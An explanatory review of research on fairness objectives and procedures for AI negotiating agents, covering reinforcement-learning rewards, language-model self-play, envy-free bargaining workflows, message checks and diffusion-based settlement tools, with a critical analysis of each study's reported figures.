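Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to learn alpha-fair decisions in an unfamiliar environment. One of their examples is two jobs competing for the same machine. Suppose one job earns 3 whenever it gets the machine and the other earns 1:

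| Goal | How often the better-paid job runs | Average payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Always | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| Proportional fairness | Half the time | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Largest minimum | A quarter of the time | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.5 |

Ju and colleagues calculate how often each action should occur in each situation, because the usual reinforcement learning shortcut of working backwards from the last decision and adding up rewards fails when the goal isn't a simple sum. Every agent's payoff is a simple sum over those frequencies, so standard optimisation software can find the fairest ones. They proved that the method's total shortfall from the best fair policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round falls by about half when the number of rounds quadruples.

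In this set-up, a central controller with no stake of its own makes all the decisions, and the jobs cannot refuse its schedule. A negotiating agent, by contrast, represents one of the two sides and controls only its own offers. Singh cites the paper in support of disparity-aware objectives for negotiation, but the paper doesn't test any negotiators.

The controller also aims for fair average payoffs, so individual outcomes can be very uneven. If it tossed a coin to decide which side got 19 and which got 1, both would average 10 and the policy would count as perfectly fair. That may be acceptable for jobs that share a machine every day, but not for two strangers who trade once.

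### Altruism and fairness in a grid world

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) built fairness into the rewards of separate learning agents. The agents were small neural networks that saw images of a grid and chose moves. The manuscript was prepared for a 2022 conference and appeared online in July 2026.

In one game, Cleanup, two agents earn rewards by collecting apples. Apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, and cleaning it earns nothing, so each agent does best if the other one cleans. Wei and colleagues replaced each agent's reward with

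score = (s × own reward^ρ + (1 − s) × other's reward^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *s* is selfishness and ρ controls the concern for equality. At ρ = 1, the score is a weighted sum of the rewards. As ρ falls, uneven outcomes score worse, and at minus infinity only the smaller reward counts.

They compared this reward with three others, running ten trials of each. Their equality measure, with two agents, is 1 minus the gap divided by the total, and the table also shows the split that each score corresponds to:

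| What each agent maximised | Combined reward per step | Equality | Equivalent split | Trials in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 83–17 | 0 |
| Total reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 97–3 | 0 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 70–30 | 2 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 62–38 | 9 |

Agents whose objective was to maximise the total reward had the least equal rewards. One cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples, and the objective gave neither an incentive to change this. Inequity-averse agents split the rewards much more evenly than selfish agents did, but their total was barely higher. Combining altruism and fairness produced the highest total and the most equal split.

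Wei and colleagues also changed one setting at a time. With selfishness fixed, a stronger concern for equality made rewards and work more even but did not noticeably change the amount of cleaning. Weaker selfishness led to more cleaning, but equality collapsed when selfishness was extremely low. These tests are fairly good evidence that the concern for equality itself changed how the agents shared rewards.

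In a second game, Harvest, equality was a poor guide to how much agents collected. Selfish agents scored 0.99 for equality and the altruistic ones 0.96, but the altruistic agents collected nearly 50% more because they did not strip the orchard bare.

An agent with the best Cleanup settings would negotiate poorly. These settings give the agent's own reward a weight of only 0.3 and set ρ to 0.2. With a surplus of 20 to divide, the agent scores highest by keeping about 5 and giving away 15. Two such agents would each try to give the other the larger share, and a selfish opponent would accept it. In Cleanup, generosity led to work that benefited both agents, whereas in a plain sale it only moves money to the other side.

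### Training language models on both sides' payoffs

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, changed the reward of actual language-model negotiators. They used the game of books, hats and balls that Lewis and colleagues had introduced, with this reward:

reward = own score + λ × other side's score

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 using a reward equal to its own score plus λ times the other side's score. They set λ to 0 (only its own score counts), 1 (the total counts) or −1 (its lead over the other side counts). In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model further on the transcripts with above-average rewards. They repeated this process up to ten times.

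| After training | Own score (λ = 0) | Total score (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score, playing a copy of itself | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Agreement rate, playing a copy of itself | 96.4% | 91.0% |
| Efficient outcomes, playing a copy of itself | 46.0% | 89.6% |
| Agreement rate with people | 76.5% | 64.0% |
| Efficient outcomes with people | 49.0% | 38.0% |

An outcome is efficient here if neither side could score more without lowering the other's score. Training on the combined score nearly doubled the share of efficient outcomes when the model played a copy of itself. The combined score itself rose much less, partly because fewer games ended in agreement, and the advantage in efficiency did not carry over to games with people.

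Most of the improvement over the untrained model was in basic competence. Before training, two copies of GPT-3.5 agreed in only 6.8% of games, and they often invented items or submitted proposals that didn't match. Liao and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned high-level negotiating tactics.

Training on the total payoff gives an agent no reason to prefer an even split, since 19–1 and 10–10 both add up to 20. When the total is fixed, no value of λ, the weight on the other side's payoff, between −1 and 1 favours an even split. Below 1, the agent always gains by taking more, and at 1 it is indifferent. Inequity aversion can favour an even split because this weight depends on who is ahead. With an envy weight of 0.6 and a guilt weight of 0.25, λ is about 0.33 for the side that is ahead and −0.38 for the side that is behind.

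With λ at −1, the agent's reward is its own payoff minus the other player's. Models trained this way reached more agreements with copies of themselves, but they did not improve against GPT-4 and often failed to agree with people.

An agent that tries to maximise the total payoff also needs some protection from one that doesn't. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B in games that include dividing items. Some agents learned from their own reward and others from the sum of both agents' rewards. A third group used Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's actions affect what the other agent learns. These agents cooperated with each other and with the agents trained on the sum, but avoided exploitation by those trained on their own reward. Their training had no penalty for unequal payoffs, so the cooperation came from what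 each agent could expect in return.

### SocialRL's fair benchmark

SocialRL's reward uses a fair deal as a benchmark, but it has no term for the other side's payoff, so it is not a fairness objective. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, developed it at Microsoft Research to make agents more loyal to their principals. They had found that leading models often gave away private information and backed down at the first resistance.

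They trained a small Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, on six tasks. In the two tasks about dividing items, the benchmark is the agent's best payoff among deals that are both efficient and envy-free. For a job contract with five terms, it is the agent's payoff in the deal that makes the smaller of the two payoffs as large as possible. The reward in these three tasks is

reward = [S(z − m) − S(−m)] / [S(1 − m) − S(−m)], where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/0.2))

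Here *z* is the agent's own payoff and *m* is the benchmark, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward rises fastest when *z* is near *m* and keeps rising once *z* is above *m*.

The earlier example with two goods shows the effect. The best fair and efficient deal for the first agent gives it all 100 units of its preferred good, worth 2 each, and 25 units of the other, worth 1 each, for a payoff of 225:

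| Deal | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | First agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each good split evenly | 150 | 150 | 0.26 |
| Each agent takes its preferred good | 200 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Benchmark deal | 225 | 150 | 0.63 |
| First agent takes everything | 300 | 0 | 1.00 |

An agent still gets the highest SocialRL reward by taking everything, and this reward can make a greedy demand more attractive than plain payoff training does. If the first agent can have 225 for certain, demanding everything increases its average payoff only if the other side accepts more than 75% of the time. Under SocialRL's reward, an acceptance rate above 63% is enough to make the demand worthwhile.

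Hua and colleagues use the benchmark to adjust for difficulty, because a payoff of 0.6 may be excellent when the two sides want the same things and poor when they don't. They state that the formula preserves the ranking of outcomes within each scenario.

For the two price tasks, they dropped the benchmark altogether. In Marketplace, where the model is the buyer, the reward is simply its surplus share, as in plain payoff training. These are the agent's average scores on each task, with GPT-5.5 for comparison:

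| Task | Benchmark in the reward | Before training | After training | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | Fair and efficient deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | Fair and efficient deal | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
| Job contract | Largest minimum payoff | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Craigslist prices | None | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
| Meeting times | None | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.702 |
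| Marketplace prices | None | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.985 |

The gains were largest on the three tasks without a fair benchmark, although the model also had more room to improve there. Its average share as the Marketplace buyer rose from 17% to 84%, leaving the seller at most 16%. Like the cologne buyer in the earlier experiment, the model started with less than half of the surplus and ended with far more. Its opening offers also became more extreme. When it was the buyer, 78% of these offers were below its target price after training, up from 3%.

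SocialRL therefore changed how a language model negotiates and made it much better at representing its principal. The scores measure only what the trained agent gained, so they don't show whether its deals became fairer.

### Dialogue Diplomats and the missing 43%

Bolleddu (2025), in *Dialogue Diplomats*, reports a large improvement in fairness from a system of negotiating agents. The agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to propose, accept, reject and counter offers. They are not language models, despite the system's name. Each agent's reward has four parts:

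reward = λ₁ × outcome + λ₂ × process + λ₃ × social + λ₄ × intrinsic

The outcome part of the reward depends on the result of the negotiation, and the process part gives feedback along the way. The social part encourages constructive behaviour, and the intrinsic part encourages exploration. Bolleddu writes that the rewards encourage fairness but gives no formula for any part and no values for the weights, so readers can't tell whether a payoff gap lowers the reward. The overall objective is the sum of the agents' payoffs plus a measure of consensus, minus a penalty for time. The sum of payoffs is the same for 19–1 and 10–10, so any preference for the even split would have to come from the consensus measure.

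The system's Gini coefficient was 0.23 (lower is more equal), compared with 0.39 to 0.48 for the five other systems. Its agents also reached consensus 94.2% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best alternative.

These results don't show what made the outcomes more equal. Bolleddu tested versions of the system with parts removed, but reports only their consensus rate and the time they took. Without the special reward, the Gini coefficient might have stayed at 0.23 or risen to 0.40.

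The reported effect of the reward on consensus is also unclear. Bolleddu reports a consensus rate of 76.3% "without reward shaping", 17.9 points below the full system, but attributes only 3.5 points to the reward. These figures are consistent only if each version tested also lacked the parts removed before it.

In *Bridging Semantics and Strategy*, Singh credits Bolleddu with a 43% reduction in the disparity between the parties' payoffs, but that figure does not appear in *Dialogue Diplomats*. The Gini coefficients reported there imply reductions of between 41% and 52%, depending on the comparison system, and 48% against their average, but none of 43%. The number may have been confused with 0.43, the Gini coefficient of one of the comparison systems, or with the 43.8% that Singh reports for a different system.

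### A "fairness" loss that rewards accurate forecasts of inequality

Singh's own system forecasts how human negotiations end. It reads the dialogue along with facts such as each side's priorities, then predicts whether there will be a deal and what each side will get. Singh trained it to minimise

loss = deal error + payoff error + 0.7 × (predicted gap − actual gap)²

and calls the last term the fairness loss. Each gap is the absolute difference between the two sides' payoffs, so it doesn't depend on who is ahead.

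Suppose a negotiation really ended with 30 for one side and 10 for the other, a gap of 20. The payoff error in this table is the average squared error over the two sides:

| Predicted payoffs | Fairness loss | Payoff error | Payoff error plus 0.7 × fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 and 20 | 400 | 100 | 380 |
| 10 and 30 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The fairness loss penalises the prediction of an equal outcome (20–20) but not the one with the wrong winner (10–30). The payoff error penalises both, and is four times as large for 10–30. When the fairness loss is added to the payoff error, the two predictions are almost equally bad.

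On the CaSiNo dialogues, adding the fairness loss reduced the average error in the predicted gap by 43.8%, from 3.79 to 2.13. On Deal or No Deal, the loss reduced this error by 25.4%. But the error in predicting each side's payoff rose from 2.56 to 2.90 on CaSiNo and by about 3% on Deal or No Deal.

The 43.8% is therefore an improvement in predicting inequality. The people in these datasets had finished negotiating before Singh's network processed their dialogues, so the network could not have changed their deals. The improvement is unsurprising, because Singh trained the network to reduce nearly the same error that the test measures.

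Singh says explicitly that the term reproduces observed gaps without imposing equality. But the paper also calls the result a gain in "equitable representation", and a reader who sees only "fairness" and "43.8% reduction" could easily conclude that negotiations became fairer.

Accurate forecasts could still be used to detect a lopsided deal early and warn the person about to accept it. A tool that did this would have to identify which side was losing, but the fairness loss does not depend on that.

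### A penalty on the gap for language-model negotiators

None of these experiments trained a language-model negotiator with a penalty for unequal payoffs and then measured how it divided the surplus. In one of the most recent studies, from October 2026, Tabacof and Joglekar also rewarded each seller only for its own results.

Two related projects come close. *FairMarket-RL* (2025) simulates a market in which, after each round of trading, a language model scores how fairly sellers treated buyers and one another. These scores count towards the traders' rewards, with a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training. However, the traders are ordinary reinforcement learners that don't negotiate in language. The bonus for fairness between sellers also goes mostly to whoever sold the most.

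*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) changes a language model's choices more directly. The researchers calculated what a purely selfish player and a moral player would each do in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, then trained copies of GPT-4o to imitate those choices. The same method could work for bargaining if researchers calculated the offers an inequity-averse negotiator would make.

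In the AgenticPay benchmark, *From Chats to Markets* counts a deal as fair and efficient if it wastes almost nothing and the product of the two sides' shares is at least 0.20. Even a 72–28 split meets that standard, but only about 8% of the deals made by Claude and by GPT-5.4 did.

A direct experiment could start with one of the existing payoff-trained buyers and subtract a guilt penalty from its reward. The training program has both sides' price limits, so it can calculate the gap between their payoffs even though the buyer can't see it. Against a seller that accepts any price above its cost, a guilt weight of 0.25 should make no difference, because the buyer still scores more by taking more, but a weight of 0.75 should move the buyer to an even split.

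A small guilt weight could change what a buyer learns to do when sellers sometimes refuse. In the earlier example, payoff training taught a buyer to hold out for 19 and close 60% of its deals, because this earned 11.4 on average and settling earned 10. With a guilt weight of 0.25, a gain of 19 counts as 14.5, so holding out scores 8.7 on average. The buyer would learn to settle for 10. Its principal would gain 1.4 less per negotiation on average, and the seller's average gain would rise from 0.6 to 10.

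The experiment should also test the trained buyer against sellers it did not face in training. A buyer that learned to estimate a seller's cost from what the seller says could overpay sellers who exaggerate their costs.

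## Can rules, procedures or settlement tools make the deals fairer?

Procedures and settlement tools can make deals fairer if both sides use them and report honestly, but most give at least one side a reason to opt out or misreport. They change how agents look for a deal, which messages they may send or who proposes the terms, but not each agent's goal. Their value depends on whether they need the sides' true valuations, whether a side can gain by misreporting them, and whether the side with the stronger agent would agree to take part.

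### A fair rule and a false limit

A simple fair rule for the camera sale sets the price halfway between the limits that the two sides report:

price = (seller's reported minimum + buyer's reported maximum) / 2

If the seller honestly reports a minimum of 40 and the buyer honestly reports a maximum of 60, the price is 50 and each side gains 10. If the seller instead reports a minimum of 50, the price rises to 55, so the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 5. Every unit of exaggeration moves the price by half a unit, until the reported limits no longer overlap. If the seller reports 50 and the buyer reports 48, there is no sale and they lose the whole surplus of 20.

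That risk may not be enough to keep the seller honest. Suppose the seller faces honest buyers whose limits are spread evenly between 40 and 80. Reporting 50 loses a quarter of the sales but raises the seller's average gain from 10 to about 13.1. The buyers' average gain falls from 10 to 5.6.

As Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies, a cleverer pricing rule generally can't remove every reason to lie without some cost, such as lost sales.

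### Searching for a split without envy

In 2024, Hua and colleagues gave language models a step-by-step bargaining procedure, which they call a workflow. They tested it on the game of books, hats and balls from Deal or No Deal, with each agent's values hidden from the other. An agent with the workflow does the following:

1. It lists every set of values the other side might have and treats them all as equally likely.
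2. It looks for divisions that might leave neither side preferring the other's share, picks the one that gives it the most points, and proposes it.
3. If the other side refuses, it lowers the probability of any values under which the other side should have accepted, and returns to step 2.

The agent still tries to get as much as it can. Fairness only limits its offers, because the workflow assumes that nobody will agree to a division in which they envy another party's share.

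A refusal by itself reveals little about the other side's values, because an agent may turn down an envy-free offer in the hope of a better one. Agents probably learned more from the conversation. In one example, an agent wrote that the balls had no value for it, and its opponent wrote that the books were not very valuable. By the end, the agents had typically narrowed the other side's values to about three possibilities. Claude 3 Opus ruled out the true values in a fifth of cases but still achieved the highest combined score, because different values often lead to the same best division.

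The researchers chose the 50 hardest negotiations, in which the two sides valued the items most similarly. An envy-free division exists in 44 of these, and the results cover those 44:

| Model on both sides | Deals reached, without and with the workflow | Envy-free outcomes, without and with | Combined score, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95%, 100% | 70%, 98% | 11.11, 12.11 |
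| GPT-4o | 64%, 100% | 39%, 100% | 7.14, 12.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48%, 100% | 27%, 93% | 5.70, 12.31 |

The best possible combined score was 12.48. People who negotiated the same cases averaged 6.64, and 45% of their outcomes were envy-free. The models tested are now old, but the experiment shows that a procedure can make deals fairer and more efficient when both agents follow it.

### When only one side follows the procedure

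Hua and colleagues also ran six pairings in which only one agent had the workflow. In all six, the agent without it scored higher. The agent with the workflow avoided offers that would make its opponent envy its share, and the opponent had no such restriction.

An agent can lose to its opponent and still do better than it would have done without the workflow. This table averages an agent's score over the two roles, going first and going second:

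| Model | Both use it | Only this agent uses it | Only the opponent uses it | Neither uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.05 | 5.29 | 6.48 | 5.56 |
| GPT-4o | 6.09 | 3.90 | 5.97 | 3.59 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.16 | 4.83 | 5.20 | 2.85 |

GPT-4o and Opus did better with the workflow whether or not their opponent used it, mainly because they reached more deals. Sonnet, the best negotiator without the workflow, did better by leaving it off. Two Sonnet agents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets 5.56 if both leave it off but would get 6.05 if both used it.

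The researchers also call Sonnet's case a prisoner's dilemma, but they analyse the two roles separately and use a score of 5.07 that appears as 5.70 in their main results. The reported total is consistent with 5.70. With that score, the second player does slightly better by using the workflow when the first player doesn't, and the dilemma disappears for agents that know their role in advance. The dilemma remains for a principal who takes both roles equally often. The differences are small for 44 negotiations, so the result for Sonnet is tentative.

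The workflow doesn't require the sides to share their true values, but a side can still gain by giving a false impression of its own. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the workflow may be vulnerable to deception. Suppose there are two books and two hats. The workflow agent values each book at 3 and each hat at 2, while its opponent wants only the hats, at 5 each. If the agent knows this, it keeps both books and one hat, worth 8 to it, and offers the other hat. The opponent gets 5 and doesn't envy the agent, since each side has one hat.

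If the opponent pretends to value each hat at 3 and each book at 2, an offer of one hat looks unfair. The agent's best envy-free proposal is then to keep the books, worth 6, and give up both hats. The lie raises the opponent's score from 5 to 10.

### Checking the messages

Other researchers have tried to regulate the exchange itself. Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through shared standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol for messages between agents and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools. These standards specify how to send a message but place no requirements on the deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* describes a framework from August 2026 that adds a program to check each message before the other agent receives it.

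The program checks each message against the rules of the negotiation and returns any that break them to the sender. It can block an offer made out of turn or after the deadline, and it keeps sealed bids hidden until the bidding closes. It can't detect a lie or a manipulative argument in a correctly formatted message.

One of the proposed rules could even favour the tougher side. It requires an agent to give a reason when it worsens its own terms two turns in a row. This could catch a confused agent, but it would also apply to ordinary concessions, while an agent that never concedes would not have to explain its behaviour.

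The researchers tested the framework on the task with two goods described earlier, in which splitting each good evenly realises 75% of the available value. They ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models from Meta:

| Model | Condition | Deals reached | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
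| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format, with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format, with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The improvement in deal rates is smaller than it looks, because the researchers read Llama 3.1's three apparent failures in free conversation and found that two were agreements their software had missed. The checks made Llama 3.1's results more consistent, but the small change for Scout could easily be due to chance.

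These figures also can't show whether the deals became fairer. If one agent took all of both goods, it would get 300 out of a possible 400, the same 75% efficiency as an even split. The study included a fairness task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, but only 1 of 24 attempts ended in agreement.

The framework did better on honesty, in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders have no reason to lie, because a bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Removing the reward for lying doesn't ensure that a model will report its value accurately, however. Scout's winning bid matched its true value of 90 in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1's did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. Llama 3.1's inaccurate bids didn't change who won, because the runner-up valued the item at only 65.

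These message checks probably wouldn't make the split much more even, because a strong agent could still open with an extreme offer and refuse to concede. A firm with such an agent would therefore have little reason to object to them.

### Generating a settlement from noise

A settlement tool takes information about both sides and proposes a deal without bargaining. The sides or their agents then accept or refuse it. Singh and colleagues built one from a diffusion model, the type of model used in many image generators.

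Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real examples and having the model learn to estimate the noise. The trained model can then generate something new by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In this tool, the model outputs only two numbers, a payoff for each side on a scale from 0 to 1. It also receives each side's no-deal payoff, budget and priorities.

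A model trained on human deals would reproduce their wasted value, so the researchers steer it during the last 25 to 40% of the steps. At each of these steps, the program calculates a penalty, which without its weights and smoothing is roughly

penalty = shortfall below the no-deal payoffs − log(first side's gain) − log(second side's gain) + excess over the feasible limit

It then nudges the two payoffs in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest. The logarithms push the proposal towards the Nash bargaining solution, as they do in proportional fairness. Steering has to start after the payoffs have taken shape. Steering from the first step cut the score on artificial data from 99% to 59%.

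The scores below are the average product of the two sides' gains, as a percentage of the product under the Nash solution:

| Data | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 artificial negotiations | 24.3% | 99.4% |
| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| Deal or No Deal | 67.5% | 88.7% |

Every steered proposal gave both sides at least their no-deal payoffs. The tool assumes that the squares of the two payoffs add up to at most 1, which makes the feasible payoffs a quarter circle. If the no-deal payoffs are zero, the Nash solution on that quarter circle gives each side 0.71, for a product of 0.5. The reported results on both human datasets imply the same benchmark of 0.5, so the scores on human data don't measure how close the tool came to the best division of the real items.

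The payoffs possible with real items rarely form a quarter circle. If two campers have identical priorities, their payoffs add up to 1 however they divide the supplies, so the product of their payoffs can't exceed 0.25. If they want completely different things, both can get everything they want, and the product is 1. A proposal near the quarter circle may therefore be impossible in the first case and wasteful in the second. The researchers also chose the tool's settings using the same test cases that produced the final scores, which tends to inflate those scores.

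The tool needs both sides' true no-deal payoffs and priorities, which its designers assume are known. A side could gain by overstating its no-deal payoff. If one side falsely reports 0.4 instead of zero, the Nash solution on the quarter circle moves from 0.71 each to 0.81 for the liar and 0.58 for the other.

### A tool that aims for equal payoffs

The tool in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, which Singh built alone, penalises the payoff gap directly. Its objective is therefore disparity-aware, although it shapes a proposal rather than a negotiator's behaviour. The penalty also rises when a side gets less than its no-deal payoff or its "security level", which is the combined value of its two favourite items when there are three to divide. The model takes the negotiation dialogue and the values each side declares as input.

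Singh compares the tool with the Nash solution. The gap here is the difference between the two sides' payoffs, divided by their total. The shortfall is how far the two sides together fall below their security levels.

| Data | Gap: Nash, tool | Shortfall: Nash, tool | Total payoff: Nash, tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.182, 0.099 | 0.030, 0.000 | 1.393, 1.353 |
| CaSiNo | 0.283, 0.021 | 0.397, 0.008 | 1.103, 1.071 |
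| Deal or No Deal | 0.136, 0.006 | 0.635, 0.009 | 1.365, 1.351 |

The tool appears to reduce the shortfall 49-fold on CaSiNo and 70-fold on Deal or No Deal, while lowering the total payoff by only 1 to 3%. The tool recommends two payoffs, and a second program then finds the real division closest to them. The tool's gap and shortfall are calculated from the recommended payoffs, but the Nash figures are calculated from real divisions, so the two aren't directly comparable.

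Suppose both sides value three items at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each has a security level of 0.8, so a recommendation of 0.8 for both has no gap and no shortfall, but no division of the items can give both sides that much. The closest gives one side the first item and the other side the remaining two, for 0.5 each and a combined shortfall of 0.6. The Nash solution picks this same division and would score 0.6 on shortfall, while the tool would score zero for its unachievable recommendation.

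This problem affects the CaSiNo results. Two favourite items out of three are worth at least two-thirds of the total to each side, so a shortfall near zero means the recommended payoffs added up to at least 1.32 on average. The payoffs in the best real divisions added up to only 1.10 on average. The study doesn't report how equal the real divisions were, so the evidence doesn't show that the tool made deals fairer.

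A much simpler program might be enough for negotiations this small. Three items can be divided between two sides in only eight ways. A program can check them all in about 0.05 milliseconds and pick the one that best fits the sides' chosen fairness rule, whereas the diffusion model takes about 350 milliseconds. Singh estimates that checking every division would become slower than the diffusion steps at around 17 items. Even then, the tool would have to search the real divisions to convert its recommendation into a deal.

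Reading the dialogue could in principle help catch false reports. In one test, Singh swapped the top two items in some agents' declared priorities but left the true order in the dialogue. The version that read the dialogue achieved a slightly higher true total, by 0.008 to 0.015. But it also did better when no priorities were swapped, and its advantage did not grow steadily with more swaps, so the test doesn't show that the tool can detect a lie. A deliberate liar would also probably tell the same lie in the dialogue.

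### Getting the stronger side to take part

A side with a better agent may refuse a settlement tool even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose the surplus is 20, and ordinary bargaining gives the stronger side 14 on average and the weaker side 4, with the remaining 2 lost to failed talks. A tool that split the surplus evenly would give each side 10, so the stronger side would rather bargain.

The stronger side would have a reason to join if the tool treated 14 and 4, the payoffs from bargaining, as the no-deal payoffs. The Nash solution would then divide only the 2 that bargaining wastes, giving the sides 15 and 5. Both are better off, but the stronger side still gets three-quarters of the surplus. If participation is voluntary and the stronger side cares only about its own payoff, the tool can recover the value lost in failed talks but can't remove the advantage of having a better agent.

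Hua and colleagues suggest enforceable agreements, or repeated dealings in which an agent uses the workflow only as long as its opponent does. Either would require a way to tell whether the other side is complying, but an agent normally can't see its opponent's instructions. A marketplace that runs the agents for both sides could check compliance and require traders to use the workflow. The stronger side would then have to choose between accepting a smaller share of each deal and losing access to the market's customers.
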